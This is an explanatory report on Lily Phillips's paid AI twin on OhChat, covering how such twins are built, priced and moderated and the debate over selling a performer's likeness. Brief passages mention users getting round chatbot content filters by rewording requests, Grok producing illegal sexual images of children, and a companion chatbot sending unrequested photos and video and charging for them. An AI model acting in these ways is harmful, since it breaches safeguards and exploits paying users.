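# Lily Phillips's paid AI twin: the October 2026 launch and the dispute over selling a performer's likeness

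## What Lily Phillips launched in October 2026

Lily AI is a chatbot that imitates the voice and appearance of Lily Phillips, a British performer who sells sexual content online. It went on sale for $9.99 at the end of October 2026 on OhChat, a London service that sells erotic chat and images from software copies of real people and from invented characters. Page Six, the gossip section of the New York Post, reported the launch on 29 October. TMZ's *Porn Star Lily Phillips Plans to 'Sleep' with 10K Men* (2026) repeated Page Six's account the same day, and IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Launches $9.99 AI Sex Twin* (2026) appeared the next morning.

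Phillips made her name on OnlyFans, a site where fans pay performers, called creators, largely for adult content. A fan typically pays a creator a monthly fee and can then buy extra photos and videos or exchange private messages with her. A creator with many thousands of subscribers cannot answer all their messages herself. OnlyFans bars chatbots from answering for her, so software that talks to fans in a creator's name has to run somewhere else.

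An AI twin, which companies such as OhChat sell as a "digital twin" or "clone", is a program that imitates a particular person's voice, looks and manner of talking. A language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next, generates the messages, and other models produce the pictures and speech. The person imitated supplies the raw material. In Polyester magazine's *OnlyFans Twins*, the OnlyFans creator Erika Amore described sending in photographs, training the voice and setting limits on what the twin may discuss or show.

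OhChat had already launched a twin of another public figure, the former glamour model Katie Price, in June 2025 under the name "Jordan". Price told Olivia Kemp of CNN that the copy was like looking at herself years ago, and said, "It's literally me." Phillips, like Price, agreed to be imitated, so Lily AI is a licensed twin. When the same techniques are used on someone who has not agreed, the result is what most people mean by a deepfake.

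### Phillips before the twin

Phillips left university in 2020 to concentrate on OnlyFans, which was already earning her thousands of pounds, according to LADbible's *OnlyFans star Lily Phillips considers launching AI version of herself for supporters*. She was little known outside her subscribers until 2024, when she had sex with 101 men in one day while the YouTube filmmaker Josh Pieters filmed it for a documentary. LADbible reported that this took 24 hours, but Brenna Cooper's *Lily Phillips sets the record straight* gives 14 hours, a figure Phillips has also used.

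Most of the reaction to the film concerned a scene in which she broke down in front of Pieters afterwards. She said then that the day had been hard and that she was not sure she would recommend it. Nearly a year later, she said on a podcast that she did not regret it and that people had taken her tears out of context. She said that the schedule had slipped, that she had worried about reaching her number, and that she had cried as anyone might after a bad day at work.

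Another of her complaints about that day is more relevant to the twin, because a chatbot does not get tired from talking. In a December 2024 interview quoted in JOE's *Lily Phillips says she's learned from mistakes*, she said she had found the talking difficult. The men had followed her online for a long time, and she wanted to give the hundredth the same energy as the first, but she could not keep that up for 14 hours.

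The stunts were also advertising. JOE reported her saying that her TikTok videos about them earned her six figures a month. The Village Voice's *Lily Phillips breaks Bonnie Blue's sex record* describes extreme stunts as a reliable source of traffic for independent adult creators. UnHerd's *How OnlyFans broke Lily Phillips* (2025) quotes her explaining that she would work up to 1,000 men by way of 300 and 500 because going straight to the largest number would lose her the profit from the smaller ones. Her competitor Bonnie Blue, a fellow creator and former friend, claimed 1,057 men in 12 hours in January 2025. In mid-2025 Phillips announced that she had reached 1,113 in the same time. NewsX reported her figure as an unconfirmed claim, and it still rests on her word and on footage that she sells.

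She began talking about an AI version of herself a few months later, at an adult-industry event in September 2025. She told The Guardian, in remarks relayed by LADbible, that fans would know it was AI but some might like to see her in positions she could not manage herself. She said an AI bot could do the splits, which would make its content different from what she already sold on her page. She also cited the money, asking, "Who doesn't want to make money from doing not a lot?"

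### What the twin offers, and what she says it lacks

The product was broader than the one she had sketched thirteen months earlier. TMZ lists texts, voice messages, pictures, videos and live cam calls, all imitating her voice and looks. The Russian news site Lenta.ru gives much the same list in *Порномодель рассказала о планах переспать с 10 тысячами мужчин за 24 часа* (2026). Unlike TMZ, it also reports that a fan can upload his own photographs, choose a scene and have the software generate an erotic video of himself with her. Lenta.ru does not explain how OhChat checks that the man in the photographs is the one uploading them.

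The cam calls are the most ambitious item. On an ordinary cam site, a performer appears live on video for a paying viewer. For Lily AI to offer the same thing, software has to produce a moving face and a matching voice quickly enough to hold a conversation. Neither account suggests that Phillips herself is on the other end of these "live" calls. TMZ described the price in the present tense but the pictures, messages and calls in the future tense, so it is not certain that everything worked on the first day.

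Phillips describes the twin fairly modestly, especially compared with Price. She told TMZ's source that there are "only so many hours in the day" and that the twin gives fans another kind of experience, "as long as people understand what they're interacting with." Lenta.ru quotes her as saying that it should convey her playful side, her humour and the way she talks. She says it cannot fully recreate the rest of her, including her moods, her experiences and her life away from the internet. A second IBTimes UK article, *Adult Star Lily Phillips Plans To 'Sleep With 10,000 Men'* (2026), also reports her stressing that the chatbot cannot replace real human connection.

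Phillips is selling the twin, but she also has a commercial reason to admit its limits. She still has her own page, and if the twin were as good as she is, fans would have little reason to keep paying for both. Calling it an extension of herself protects her page while advertising the twin.

When Phillips first pitched the idea in 2025, she emphasized the body and income for little effort. By the launch, she was talking about personality and being available to more people than she can answer. She made the remark about easy money at a trade event more than a year before she had anything to promote, so it is probably the better guide to why she was interested, though her later reasons may also be true. She has consistently said that fans should know they are dealing with AI.

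### "10,000 men in 24 hours"

Most of the headlines were about the 10,000 men Phillips reportedly planned to sleep with in a day, with the help of her digital double. TMZ rightly put the word "sleep" in quotation marks, because the encounters would be simulated. The men would exchange messages, pictures or calls with a program rather than meet Phillips.

Ten thousand customers in 24 hours would get less than nine seconds each if they came one at a time, so the figure only makes sense for software that can serve many at once. The 101 men over 14 hours averaged a little more than eight minutes each, and her claim of 1,113 in 12 hours would leave about 39 seconds each. Ten thousand is not a large number for software. LLMBase's *AI Companion Platforms OhChat and SinfulX Expand Digital Twin Technology* (2026), a summary of reporting by Wired, puts OhChat's user count at 400,000 in March 2026,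 and one in forty of them would be enough to reach 10,000.

The slogan is best read as publicity. It continues the series Phillips described to interviewers in 2024 and 2025, in which each number exceeds the last and brings attention. Neither TMZ nor Lenta.ru gives a date for the 24 hours, says what would count as an encounter, or names anyone who would count them. Ten thousand men paying $9.99 each would come to $99,900, so the number could as easily be a sales target as a record attempt.

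Lenta.ru reports Phillips saying that she will no longer chase records and would rather build something lasting, with different projects that show different sides of her. But the same article opens with the claim that she launched the twin to beat her previous record. These could both be true if the record was only a way to attract attention, since the twin lets her keep announcing bigger numbers without organising another event. She also had practical reasons to give up the events. Phillips announced that the footage of the 1,113 event would go to Fansly, a rival subscription site, and The Village Voice mentioned tighter restrictions at OnlyFans in connection with the move.

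It is unclear whether Phillips will keep to what she said at the launch, which was a statement of intent made during a promotion. Riverfront Times' *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Says Her First Gangbang Was an Accident*, an undated piece from when she was 24, describes a move to Australia, a rebaptism and a new boyfriend, and reports that fans had begun to wonder whether she was easing up. She then posted a video advertising another group scene. Her launch statement is clearer than anything those fans had to judge by.

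### How far to trust the coverage

Several outlets in at least four countries covered the launch, and the Lithuanian site 15min.lt was still running the story in November, in *Skandalingoji „OnlyFans“ žvaigždė atrado būdą, kaip „patenkinti“ 10 tūkst. vyrų per parą* (2026). Most of these outlets repeated someone else's reporting. TMZ credits Page Six, and Lenta.ru credits Creatorzine, a British publication about online creators. There may be as few as two original accounts, and it is unclear whether Page Six and Creatorzine each interviewed Phillips or worked from the same publicity material.

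Creatorzine is run by the team behind Jam Press, according to its own press release. Jam Press is a news agency that sells viral and human-interest stories to publishers and runs PR campaigns for brands. The release also advertises JamPrime, a service that helps "founders, brands and creators" get into the media. None of this shows that Phillips or OhChat paid for the article, but the fullest account of her views on the twin came through a business with an interest in favourable coverage of creators. That account was then translated into Russian, so her exact words are hard to recover from it.

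Some outlets also got details wrong. Lenta.ru wrote that Phillips became famous by sleeping with a thousand men in 12 hours, but she was already famous from the documentary about her sleeping with 101 men. 15min.lt described her claim of 1,113 men as quite recent, though it was more than a year old.

IBTimes UK is a weak source for a different reason. It announced another performer's AI twin launch and then withdrew the claim, so it adds little weight to other reports of a launch. On 11 November 2026 it published *Ex-Adult Star Lana Rhoades Launches $13.99 AI Twin To Continue Career* (2026), which concerned a different company, Candy AI. In the article's summary, the outlet wrote only that Rhoades "plans" to launch a twin. Less than an hour later it published *Former Adult Star Says She Is Launching an AI Twin* (2026), and wrote in the summary that neither the launch nor the partnership was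 confirmed.

The basic facts about Lily AI are better supported than that episode might suggest. In both lines of reporting, one from Page Six and one from Creatorzine, Phillips herself describes a twin on OhChat that imitates her voice and looks, and the two agree on most of its features. Each of three other details appears in only one line of reporting. Lenta.ru got the photo uploads and the promise to stop chasing records from Creatorzine, and TMZ got the claim that the twin is "continuously updated via real-time data" from Page Six. Neither TMZ nor Lenta.ru reports that a journalist tried the product, so for now, claims about how well it imitates her rest on what she and its makers say.

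TMZ and Lenta.ru do not report how many subscribers the twin has, how much it has earned, what share of the revenue Phillips receives, how long her agreement with OhChat lasts or what happens to the twin if she wants to end it. TMZ writes that fans can have sexual encounters with the twin for $9.99 but does not say whether this is a monthly charge or a single payment. It is probably monthly, since OhChat was selling monthly plans at between $5 and $30 in March 2026, according to LLMBase. It is also unclear whether the fee covers videos and cam calls, which take far more computing power than text, or whether those are extras.

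TMZ repeats the phrase about real-time data without explaining it, and it could mean several things. OhChat might add Phillips's new posts and photographs to the twin as she publishes them, so that it can chat about what she did last week. That would require a steady supply of material from her and make the twin a running record of her public life. The software might instead store what each customer writes and adjust its replies to him, in which case the data would be fans' sexual conversations. The phrase might also be marketing, with no particular mechanism behind it.

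## How OhChat builds, prices and runs a twin

TMZ and Lenta.ru barely explain how OhChat made Lily AI, but the company's executives have described their usual process in interviews about earlier twins. It takes about an hour of the creator's time, and the software can produce the twin within hours. The interviews predate OhChat's live calls, so they explain the twin's texts, pictures and voice messages better than its newest features.

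### What the creator supplies

OhChat picks its creators by hand, its chief executive, Nic Young, says in Blockcast's podcast interview *Inside the Crypto & AI-Powered Adult Playground with Oh's Nic Young*. Many come through Erika Coppel, the head of marketing, who used to work at OnlyFans, or through creators who have already joined. Each creator chooses how explicit the twin may be and signs an agreement that fixes the revenue split. Kemp reports in *‘She never sleeps’* that, according to Young, the agreement also sets exact rules for the twin's behaviour.

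The creator then sends in photographs. In GamesBeat's *OhChat brings back 1990s Playboy Playmates, with AI bodies and real voices*, chief operating officer Felix Henderson asks for at least 30, including ten of the face. Erika Amore told Polyester that she sent hers in separate sets, some suitable for any audience, some topless and some explicit.

OhChat records a creator's voice through a bot on the messaging app Telegram, which sends her 50 questions to answer in voice notes. Henderson wants about 30 minutes of speech, or about 36 seconds an answer. OhChat uses the recordings to train the twin's voice and to learn what sort of person the creator is. It also asks for examples of her text messages, because people rarely type the way they talk.

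OhChat can build a twin from photographs and voice recordings from different periods. It made twins of five former Playboy models using photographs the women had kept from their modelling days in the 1990s. It had no recordings from that time, so it used their present-day voices.

After that, the creator's main job is promotion. Young said on Blockcast that OhChat generates material for creators to post on social media, and that a twin will probably earn more if its creator advertises it more.

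### Fitting an image generator to one face

An image generator typically starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written description, until a picture is left. It learns to do this from a huge number of captioned images. The prompt "a woman on a beach" produces a plausible picture of no particular person. Developers have to add information about a particular woman to get pictures of her.

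One common way to make an image model reproduce a creator's likeness is to train it further on her photographs. Retraining the whole model on 30 pictures would be expensive and could damage its general ability, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small correction to it. If W is one of the model's large matrices (tables of numbers), the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices and the only parts trained. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 16, where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, needs only 131,072, less than 1% as many. A company can store a separate correction for each creator and load it when a fan asks for her picture.

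Domus' *The future of AI?* (2025) names LoRA as part of the method behind Bella Storm, an invented "AI sex worker" whose pictures come from an image generator called Flux. Young has been less specific about OhChat, telling Polyester that the company starts with an open-source model trained on publicly available images, then uses the creator's photographs to show it what any person in the picture should look like. This fits LoRA, but it would also fit a method that gives the generator reference photographs each time it makes a picture, without further training. Such methods can work from very few photographs, so the request for 30 suggests that OhChat does train on them.

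For the photo uploads that Lenta.ru reported, the software probably uses a fan's pictures as references rather than training on them first, because he will want his video soon. It also has to keep his face distinct from the creator's and avoid the problem Young described, in which every person in the picture gets her features.

### Cloning the voice

A speech generator learns to turn text into sound from recordings of many speakers. To clone a voice, developers give the generator a numerical description of one speaker's voice, covering traits such as pitch, accent and rhythm, and it can then read any text in that voice. Current systems can work from a few seconds of audio. With a longer recording, a company can also adjust the generator itself, which usually makes it sound more like the speaker across a wider range of moods. OhChat asks for half an hour of speech, which suggests that it does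 this, although it may want that much partly because it needs the answers.

Voice notes about a creator's life and character may not capture the voice fans pay to hear. Unless the bot also asks her to perform, the software has to generate a flirtatious voice from recordings of her answering questions.

### The character and its memory

Young told Kemp in June 2025 that OhChat used Meta's language model. On Blockcast he called the characters "mostly prompt based". A prompt is text the model receives before it writes anything, so OhChat can give one model a different description for each twin and probably does not train a separate model for each creator.

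OhChat's chatbot probably works the way companion chatbots generally do. When a fan sends a message, the software assembles a document containing the character's description, the rules she must follow, examples of how she texts, any notes about the fan and the latest part of the conversation. The language model then predicts her next message. If the fan wants a picture or a voice note, the software sends a description to the image generator or a script to the speech generator. The language model retains nothing from the exchange, so the software has to assemble the document again for the next message.

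The twin's memory is therefore whatever the software writes down and puts back into that document. Long conversations soon become too long to include in full, so a service may store short notes about each customer, such as his job or his dog's name, and search them for anything relevant. Kemp's article opens by describing a twin that remembers its customers. Later that year, Henderson more cautiously told GamesBeat that the characters had some memory but did not take in everything a fan told them. Young called long-term recall "the next frontier" and said that Replika, an older companion chatbot, was good at picking up details about its users. Both men spoke well before Lily AI launched, and its memory may be better.

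Young's plans may explain the "real-time data" that TMZ mentioned. He said OhChat could use its users' conversations to improve its models. He also wanted to sell other companies access to those models, so they would benefit too. He said the company was also building characters with simulated lives, so that they behave consistently from day to day. This is harmless fiction for an invented character, but a twin of Phillips that worked this way would tell fans about things she had not done, unless OhChat tied the simulation to her real posts.

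Young said OhChat had also built a way for characters to open their own Telegram accounts and message users first. It is unclear whether Lily AI does this.

### Four levels of explicitness

OhChat sorts its twins into four levels of explicitness, and each creator chooses one. Katie Price's twin, Jordan, is at level two, which Kemp describes as sexual chat and topless pictures without full nudity or simulated sex. Level four allows full nudity and sexual scenarios, according to LLMBase. Neither account defines levels one and three. Henderson said creators could choose anything from safe-for-work to fully X-rated, so level one presumably has little or no sexual content.

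Creators differ in how explicit they let their twins be. Shauna Sand, a former Playboy model, chose the most explicit setting because it gave fans the most freedom. Julian Shaw, an OnlyFans creator who spoke to Polyester, limited his twin to shirtless pictures similar to those already on his social media, and hoped it would lead people to his paid page.

Neither TMZ nor Lenta.ru gives the level of Phillips's twin. If fans can generate erotic videos of themselves with her, as Lenta.ru reported, level two is probably too low. Level four seems most likely given what she already sells, but that is a guess.

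A creator's level is a rule that OhChat applies to software that could usually produce more than the level allows. An image generator trained on pictures of many other bodies can generate what a creator's own photographs don't show. Price's limits therefore depend on OhChat blocking certain requests or checking the results before a fan sees them.

OhChat also sets limits on every twin. Young told Polyester that it heavily polices conversations involving minors or a lack of consent. It also bans spanking, which he acknowledged was legal, because he wanted to stay away from physical violence. He argued on Blockcast that AI makes such rules easier to enforce, since a company can block forbidden material before the software creates it, while a site where people talk to each other can only moderate what they have already said. This is reasonable, but it depends on how good the filters are. Users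 of many chatbots have got round filters by rewording their requests, and Young gave no figure for how often OhChat's fail.

It is less clear who sets the platform's overall limits on content. The Grid's *Oh*, a profile in a directory of crypto companies, describes a digital token whose holders vote on which legal content stays uncensored. If OhChat runs such votes, token holders could loosen or tighten the general rules, although a creator's own level could still be stricter.

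### What a live call requires

During a live call, the software has to transcribe the caller's speech, write a reply, speak it in the cloned voice and draw a face whose lips match the words. People usually answer each other within a fraction of a second, so the software has very little time to respond. At 25 frames a second, it has 40 milliseconds to produce each frame. Sand told GamesBeat that chats with a twin last between three and thirty minutes. A thirty-minute call at that rate would need 45,000 frames.

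Developers save time by overlapping the steps, so that the speech for the first sentence starts playing while the language model is still generating the second. They can also animate a single photograph and show only the head and shoulders. Customers of an adult cam service are likely to want full-body movement, but it is more difficult to produce, so Lily AI's calls may be closer to a video chat with a talking portrait than to an ordinary cam show.

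Small developers can already build simpler versions. Li built a prototype called Kameo.Chat in a few weeks, mostly by having the AI model Claude Opus write the code, and announced it on the software-launch site Product Hunt. A user uploads a picture of a character, types a message, and gets a lip-synced video reply in about five seconds, which is fast enough for a video message but awkwardly slow for a conversation. LemonSlice's *Pricing that grows with you* advertises a more advanced commercial service that lets customers change an avatar's clothes during a live call. Neither product has any known link to OhChat.

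LemonSlice charges for its avatars by the minute, in line with its costs, because a live call needs new video frames constantly until the caller hangs up. Many text conversations can share one processor, since each fan spends most of his time reading and typing. GamesBeat wrote in 2025 that nothing would prevent 10,000 fans, the same number as in Phillips's slogan, from interacting with the same Playmate at once. This is believable for text, but 10,000 simultaneous video calls would probably take thousands of processors.

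### What $9.99 buys

OhChat has changed its prices several times. TMZ's *Brandi Glanville Joins A.I. Girlfriend Site* (2026) gives the most recent ones in an article about the former *Real Housewives* star's twin, which went on sale five weeks before Phillips's. The article lists three monthly packages with different levels of access, but not what each includes.

| Date | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Reported by |
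|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $4.99 | $9.99 | $29.99 | Kemp |
| Later in 2025 | $4.99 | $14.99 | $29.99 | GamesBeat |
| March 2026 | $5 | not given | $30 | LLMBase |
| September 2026 | $10 | $20 | $40 | TMZ |

In June 2025, $4.99 a month bought unlimited texts, $9.99 added a limited number of voice notes and pictures, and $29.99 removed the limits. GamesBeat gave a higher middle price and said the cheapest plan had a message quota, so OhChat may have cut that plan's offering within a few months. Young had warned users in a comment on Product Hunt's *OhChat* that pricing, like most of the product, was changing in real time.

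Between June 2025 and September 2026, OhChat doubled the price of its cheapest package and raised the price of its most expensive by a third. The $9.99 charged for Phillips's twin would have bought the middle plan in June 2025 but now matches the cheapest. Subscribers who pay it may therefore get mostly text, with the videos and cam calls mentioned in headlines reserved for the $20 and $40 packages. The $9.99 is probably OhChat's standard entry fee rather than a price set for Phillips. It is unclear whether one subscription covers every twin on the site or only hers.

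None of the reports on OhChat's prices says whether video or live calls cost extra, but its rival Candy AI rations video. *Candy AI Review 2026* (2026), published by AI Girlfriend App Guide, which earns referral fees from Candy AI and may be generous to it, describes a plan bought for $9.99 in November 2026 that included unlimited text and 100 tokens for other media. A photograph cost two tokens and a 15-second video cost 24, so the monthly allowance covered about one minute of video. The chatbot also sent the reviewer a photograph and a video without being asked, and charged for both. OhChat faces similar costs and has a similar reason to ration video, whether through tokens or its more expensive packages.

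### From crypto start-up to 400,000 users

OhChat is the consumer product of a company called Oh, which began as both a crypto business and an adult one. Young and his co-founder had run a marketing agency with crypto clients. He said on Blockcast that they chose the adult industry because it reached so many people and because they thought crypto could fix its messy payments and ownership. Besides licensed twins, they planned invented characters that users could create, own and trade.

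The sources disagree about when OhChat started. The Grid says it was founded in September 2024, Kemp says it launched that October, and Product Hunt's *OhChat* (2024) dates its launch on that site to 8 November. These dates are compatible, since companies often announce a product on Product Hunt after it has opened. Polyester gives 2022 as the founding year, which may refer to earlier work by the founders or be a mistake.

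In January 2025 Oh announced that it had raised $4.5 million in a first funding round from investors including Tangent and Big Brain Holdings, according to CryptoSlate's *Oh raises $4.5 million to empower creators through AI and Web3 fusion*. OhChat then had nearly 100,000 users in 174 countries. The company planned to launch a token on the Solana blockchain within three months. The Grid later listed the token among Oh's assets, with uses including platform discounts and trading characters.

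OhChat had 200,000 users and 20 signed creators in June 2025, according to Kemp. GamesBeat reported 300,000 users and more than 100 creators later that year, when the company had a staff of 20. By March 2026, according to LLMBase, it had 400,000 users and 250 creators, 90% of them women.

OhChat gained roughly 20,000 users a month in the first half of 2025 and slightly more between June 2025 and March 2026. The number of creators grew much faster over the second period. OhChat had about 10,000 users per signed creator in June 2025 and 1,600 in March 2026, so newer twins were competing for a smaller average audience. The real audience is probably smaller still, since some users talk only to invented characters and the company's totals may include people who signed up once and never paid. All of these figures come from OhChat.

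### Which AI models it can use

A service like OhChat can get a language model in two ways. It can send each conversation to a company such as OpenAI and pay for the replies. That company can then see how its model is being used and cut the service off. Or the service can download a model that a developer has released and run it on its own computers. The developer's licence still applies, but the developer can't turn the model off. OhChat's use of a Meta model and an open-source image generator suggests that it took the second route. The Grid describes OhChat's models as "proprietary" and "uncensored", which probably means that OhChat trained downloaded models further to stop them refusing sexual requests.

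OpenAI planned to enter this market by offering "erotica for verified adults" in ChatGPT but dropped the idea in March 2026, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*. Its investors were alarmed after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced illegal sexual images of children. OpenAI was also worried about its age checks, which got users' ages wrong more than 10% of the time. At that error rate, a service with hundreds of millions of users would let in a great many minors.

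This probably helped OhChat, which lost a potential competitor and was not known to depend on OpenAI's models. Tracey Follows, a futurist interviewed by Axios, expected the big AI companies to stay out and smaller ones to build an AI equivalent of OnlyFans. Young had already been describing OhChat in similar terms for a year.

Follows was wrong about at least one big company. Loupia (2026), in *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos*, reported on 18 October that Meta stood by the sexually explicit conversations of Muse, its adults-only AI agent. Muse is Meta's own product, so this alone does not change what outside companies may do with Meta's downloadable models, but people who want an explicit chatbot can now get one from one of the world's largest technology companies. OhChat's main advantage over Muse is that it can sell exclusive twins of people whom fans already follow. Young made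 a similar argument on Blockcast, saying that almost anyone could build a generic AI girlfriend with open-source tools.

The AI companies' rules also cover more than sexual content. OpenAI's *Service terms* forbid customers of one of its voice tools from reproducing a person's voice without express consent, and require them to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. A licensed twin could meet both conditions.

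For creators, Meta's rules for Instagram may matter more than its rules for Muse. Loupia reported that adult creators complained of a double standard, because Meta kept restricting their Instagram accounts while allowing its own chatbot to sext. OhChat relies on creators to advertise their twins on social media, so these restrictions could leave a twin with fewer customers, even though Meta doesn't control what happens on OhChat.

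## The case for and the case against selling an AI twin

Most public defenders of licensed twins also sell them. Phillips, Katie Price and the former adult film star Jenna Jameson each have one on OhChat, Nic Young runs OhChat, and the performer Riley Reid co-founded a similar service called Clona. They have an obvious financial interest, but they also know the work and how hard it can be on the people who do it. OhChat's main named critics are three academics and a lawyer, who spoke to CNN when Price's twin launched in June 2025.

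### More fans than hours

Phillips's argument starts from the point that she "can't personally be available to everyone all the time," as she put it in remarks that TMZ repeated. Software can answer everyone at once, so fans who would otherwise have heard nothing get a reply without taking up her time.

Price likewise told Kemp that her twin is available while she sleeps, so it can offer fans a round-the-clock connection that her OnlyFans page can't. The OhChat creator Julian Shaw told Polyester that people "want what they want now" and that a synthetic reply is at least immediate.

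The argument for selling an AI twin is strongest when the twin is compared with what fans often get already. Some busy creators hire chatters, workers who write to fans while posing as the creator, and a fan who pays for those messages doesn't know who is writing to him. Selling him a twin that he knows is software is more honest.

A twin can also take on requests that a creator would find dangerous or degrading. Developers of AI girlfriends argued in The Guardian's *‘Obedient, yielding and happy to follow’* (2025) that AI performers don't get exhausted at the end of a shift or feel humiliated by clients' demands. Elaina St James, who also has a twin on OhChat, told Polyester that there were group scenes she would never perform and risks she would never take with her body, but she was happy for fans to have a fantasy of her skydiving naked.

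It is doubtful that the twin gives every fan more of what was scarce. It can supply quick, flirtatious replies, but a fan who wants Phillips herself to have noticed him can't get that from her twin, however many messages it sends. Phillips partly concedes this when she calls the twin "another experience".

### Earning after the filming stops

Performers have a financial reason to want income that doesn't depend on filming. Studios normally pay them once per scene, and they have struggled for years to get royalties, according to The Daily Beast's *How Porn Stars Are Fighting Back Against AI*. In the Sun Journal, Sophie Dee, who had spent 20 years in the business, compared adult models to athletes. She said they get "one check", with no residuals (later payments when a scene is shown or sold again) and no health insurance. Her AI twin, SophieAI, made money from every fan who used it and produced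 pictures in which Dee, then 39, looked younger.

A performer's name can keep attracting viewers long after that one payment, and most of the money then goes to other people. An AI twin lets her sell her name again without more filming, since she can supply the photographs and voice recordings once. Young described the result to Kemp as "unlimited passive income".

St James, at 58, told Polyester she found being on camera harder and wanted to retire someday. She hoped AI could carry on the brand she had built, perhaps forever. Reid wanted to leave pornography before people began saying she should have left already, and thought a twin might give her a longer career. Jameson, 52, has no interest in going back to adult work but has a twin on OhChat.

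Young's phrase "without having to do anything again" is an exaggeration, because he also said that twins earn more when their creators advertise them. His argument still holds, because promoting a twin is much easier than filming, particularly for someone who has decided never to film again.

### Lana Rhoades's return

Lana Rhoades is a good test of this argument because she had left the industry and said she regretted joining it. It was unclear at first whether her twin existed, because IBTimes UK reported on 11 November 2026 that the twin was launching that day at $13.99 and then withdrew the claim. IBTimes UK added in its second report that Candy AI's public directory of creators didn't list her.

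The first report was right in substance. Bourbeau (2026), in *Le retour de Lana Rhoades*, wrote on 30 November that Candy AI had been offering an "official version" of Rhoades since the middle of the month, under a commercial agreement with her. In Israel, Walla's *לנה רודס חוזרת לעשות פורנו* (2026) also reported the launch. Bourbeau gives a price of $18.99 a month, probably in Canadian dollars because he writes for a Canadian magazine, which would be about US$13.99. The second IBTimes UK report may have been accurate about the directory when it appeared, but its doubts about the partnership proved unfounded. It is unclear whether the twin went on sale on the 11th or a few days later.

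Rhoades entered the industry in 2016 and left after eight months. According to Bourbeau, her videos drew about 345 million views on Pornhub in 2019, and she was still the site's fifth most popular search in 2025. She said in 2021 that she would probably have deleted all her videos if she had owned the rights. In September 2024 she told *Interview Magazine* that she planned an "AI Lana" that could continue her career without new footage of her.

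Her case supports the narrow claim, because she stopped filming in 2017 and still found a company willing to sell her likeness, without having to undress for a camera again. Bourbeau gives neither her share nor the number of subscribers, so it is unclear whether she earns much from it. Few former performers have anything like her audience, so a good result for her would be weak evidence of what an ordinary one could expect.

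It also shows a drawback that defenders tend to leave out. The twin reproduces Rhoades as she was at 19, the age at which she began the work she came to regret, and customers can direct their own videos of it. Rhoades wanted her old scenes to disappear, but she has now licensed an unlimited supply of new ones. She may see this as a fair exchange, because she had no say over the old videos and could negotiate this time. Bourbeau is more troubled, and writes that Rhoades's absence has itself become a product.

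### A copy she controls

Reid joined in mainly because she thought other people would copy her whether she agreed or not. Her father, a programmer, had realised that AI was making his job obsolete and decided to learn to work with it. She applied the same reasoning to pornography in 404 Media's 2023 interview *Riley Reid on AI*, saying that if she didn't take part, "someone else is going to steal my likeness and do it without me."

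This had already happened to Reid, who was one of the most popular characters on Janitor.ai and Chub.ai, two sites where hobbyists build their own chatbots, although she had nothing to do with making those chatbots. The tools have improved since. *Porn Piracy* (2026), from the adult industry trade publication XBIZ, describes pirates using scrapers and generative AI. In LADbible's *Adult worker of 30 years speaks out on new ‘disturbing’ trend*, a sex worker complains that when people use AI to make fetish videos with her likeness, the "labour and payment" of making them herself disappears.

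Defenders argue that a performer who can't prevent copies is better off with one she has approved and gets paid for. To approve hers, Reid said, she and a colleague spent weeks talking to and correcting a version that Clona's engineers had built from her YouTube videos, podcasts, interviews and explicit scenes. It invented a dog for her called Max, when her dog is called Sweetpea. She also refused to let it encourage a sexual practice that she thought could injure the men who tried it.

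Reid expected to keep checking the twin's replies to users and editing those that didn't sound like her. That gives her real control, more than a performer has over a hobbyist's bot. It also means she or her team would see some of what fans had written, which some fans might not expect.

Jameson gave a similar reason in Us Weekly's *Jenna Jameson Introduces 'Real and Fun' AI Digital Twin*, published in May 2026. She would only use a platform that put creators in control of their twins and didn't allow "random cloning or deepfake-style replication". On OhChat, she said, "only Jenna can create Jenna." Young told Kemp that creators can also stop or delete their twins whenever they like.

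Cherie DeVille, another performer, is more concerned with who owns the business. In *Cherie DeVille Talks AI Clones and Creator Ownership in WIRED Feature*, which reads like publicity for her, Anderson (2026) quotes her as saying that creators can build their own income from AI or let its makers take "the lion's share". Reid, who co-founded the company that sold her own twin, fits this advice better than Phillips does. TMZ doesn't mention Phillips having a stake in OhChat.

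But a licensed twin doesn't get rid of the unlicensed ones. OhChat can promise that only Jameson can create a Jameson twin on its platform, but it has no control over Chub.ai. To win back money from the copyists, she needs fans to prefer the official version, as many listeners came to prefer paid streaming to pirated music. Some probably will, because it has her real voice or because they want her to be paid. But her rules limit the licensed twin, so fans who want something she has forbidden still have a reason to go elsewhere.

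### Adults buying a labelled fantasy

Someone who doubts the other arguments might still accept a simpler one about freedom. The performer and the customer are both adults, the performer agreed to the product, and the customer knows it is software. Neither deceives the other, and people have long paid for sexual fantasies they knew were performances. Anyone who wants to stop the sale should therefore have to show that it harms somebody.

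Phillips agrees that fans must know what they are buying, and IBTimes UK reports that she presented consent and transparency as central to the launch. Jameson said her twin could entertain fans while they clearly understood what it was.

Young sets a weaker condition than Phillips. He told Kemp that OhChat was very clear about its use of AI, both "upfront" and throughout its offering, but that it wasn't in users' interest "to be reminded overtly" of it. He called this a balance between immersion and transparency. A customer can know on the first day that he is talking to an AI and still lose awareness of it after months of affectionate messages, so disclosure at the start satisfies Phillips's condition only if he keeps it in mind.

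Jameson also hoped that her twin would give fans companionship, confidence or "a sense of being heard". Reid was delighted when someone testing hers during a stressful week found its suggestions for relaxing therapeutic. She said some of her OnlyFans subscribers wanted advice or just someone to tell about their day, and she wanted the twin to serve them too. These benefits are attractive but harder to defend as fantasy, because a fan may believe that the performer listened to him, which someone watching a film usually doesn't.

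### Left behind and still exploited

The critics' statements to Kemp, most of them only a sentence or two long, were about OhChat in general and Price's twin in particular. TMZ's account of the Phillips launch sixteen months later quotes only Phillips. No named expert appears to have criticised Lily AI itself by early December 2026; the closest is Bourbeau's column, which is about Rhoades.

Eleanor Drage, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, said that OhChat creates the right conditions for the human to be "left behind completely – while still being exploited". A performer hands over her photographs and voice at the start, and the company can then sell the twin without any more work from her. She has much less to bargain with and loses most of her influence over the business, but the company can keep profiting from her face and name.

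Young and Drage agree on much of this. Young advised creators, "Just don't touch it at all," and promised that the money would still come in. He presents this as freedom from work, but Drage thinks it makes the performer dispensable.

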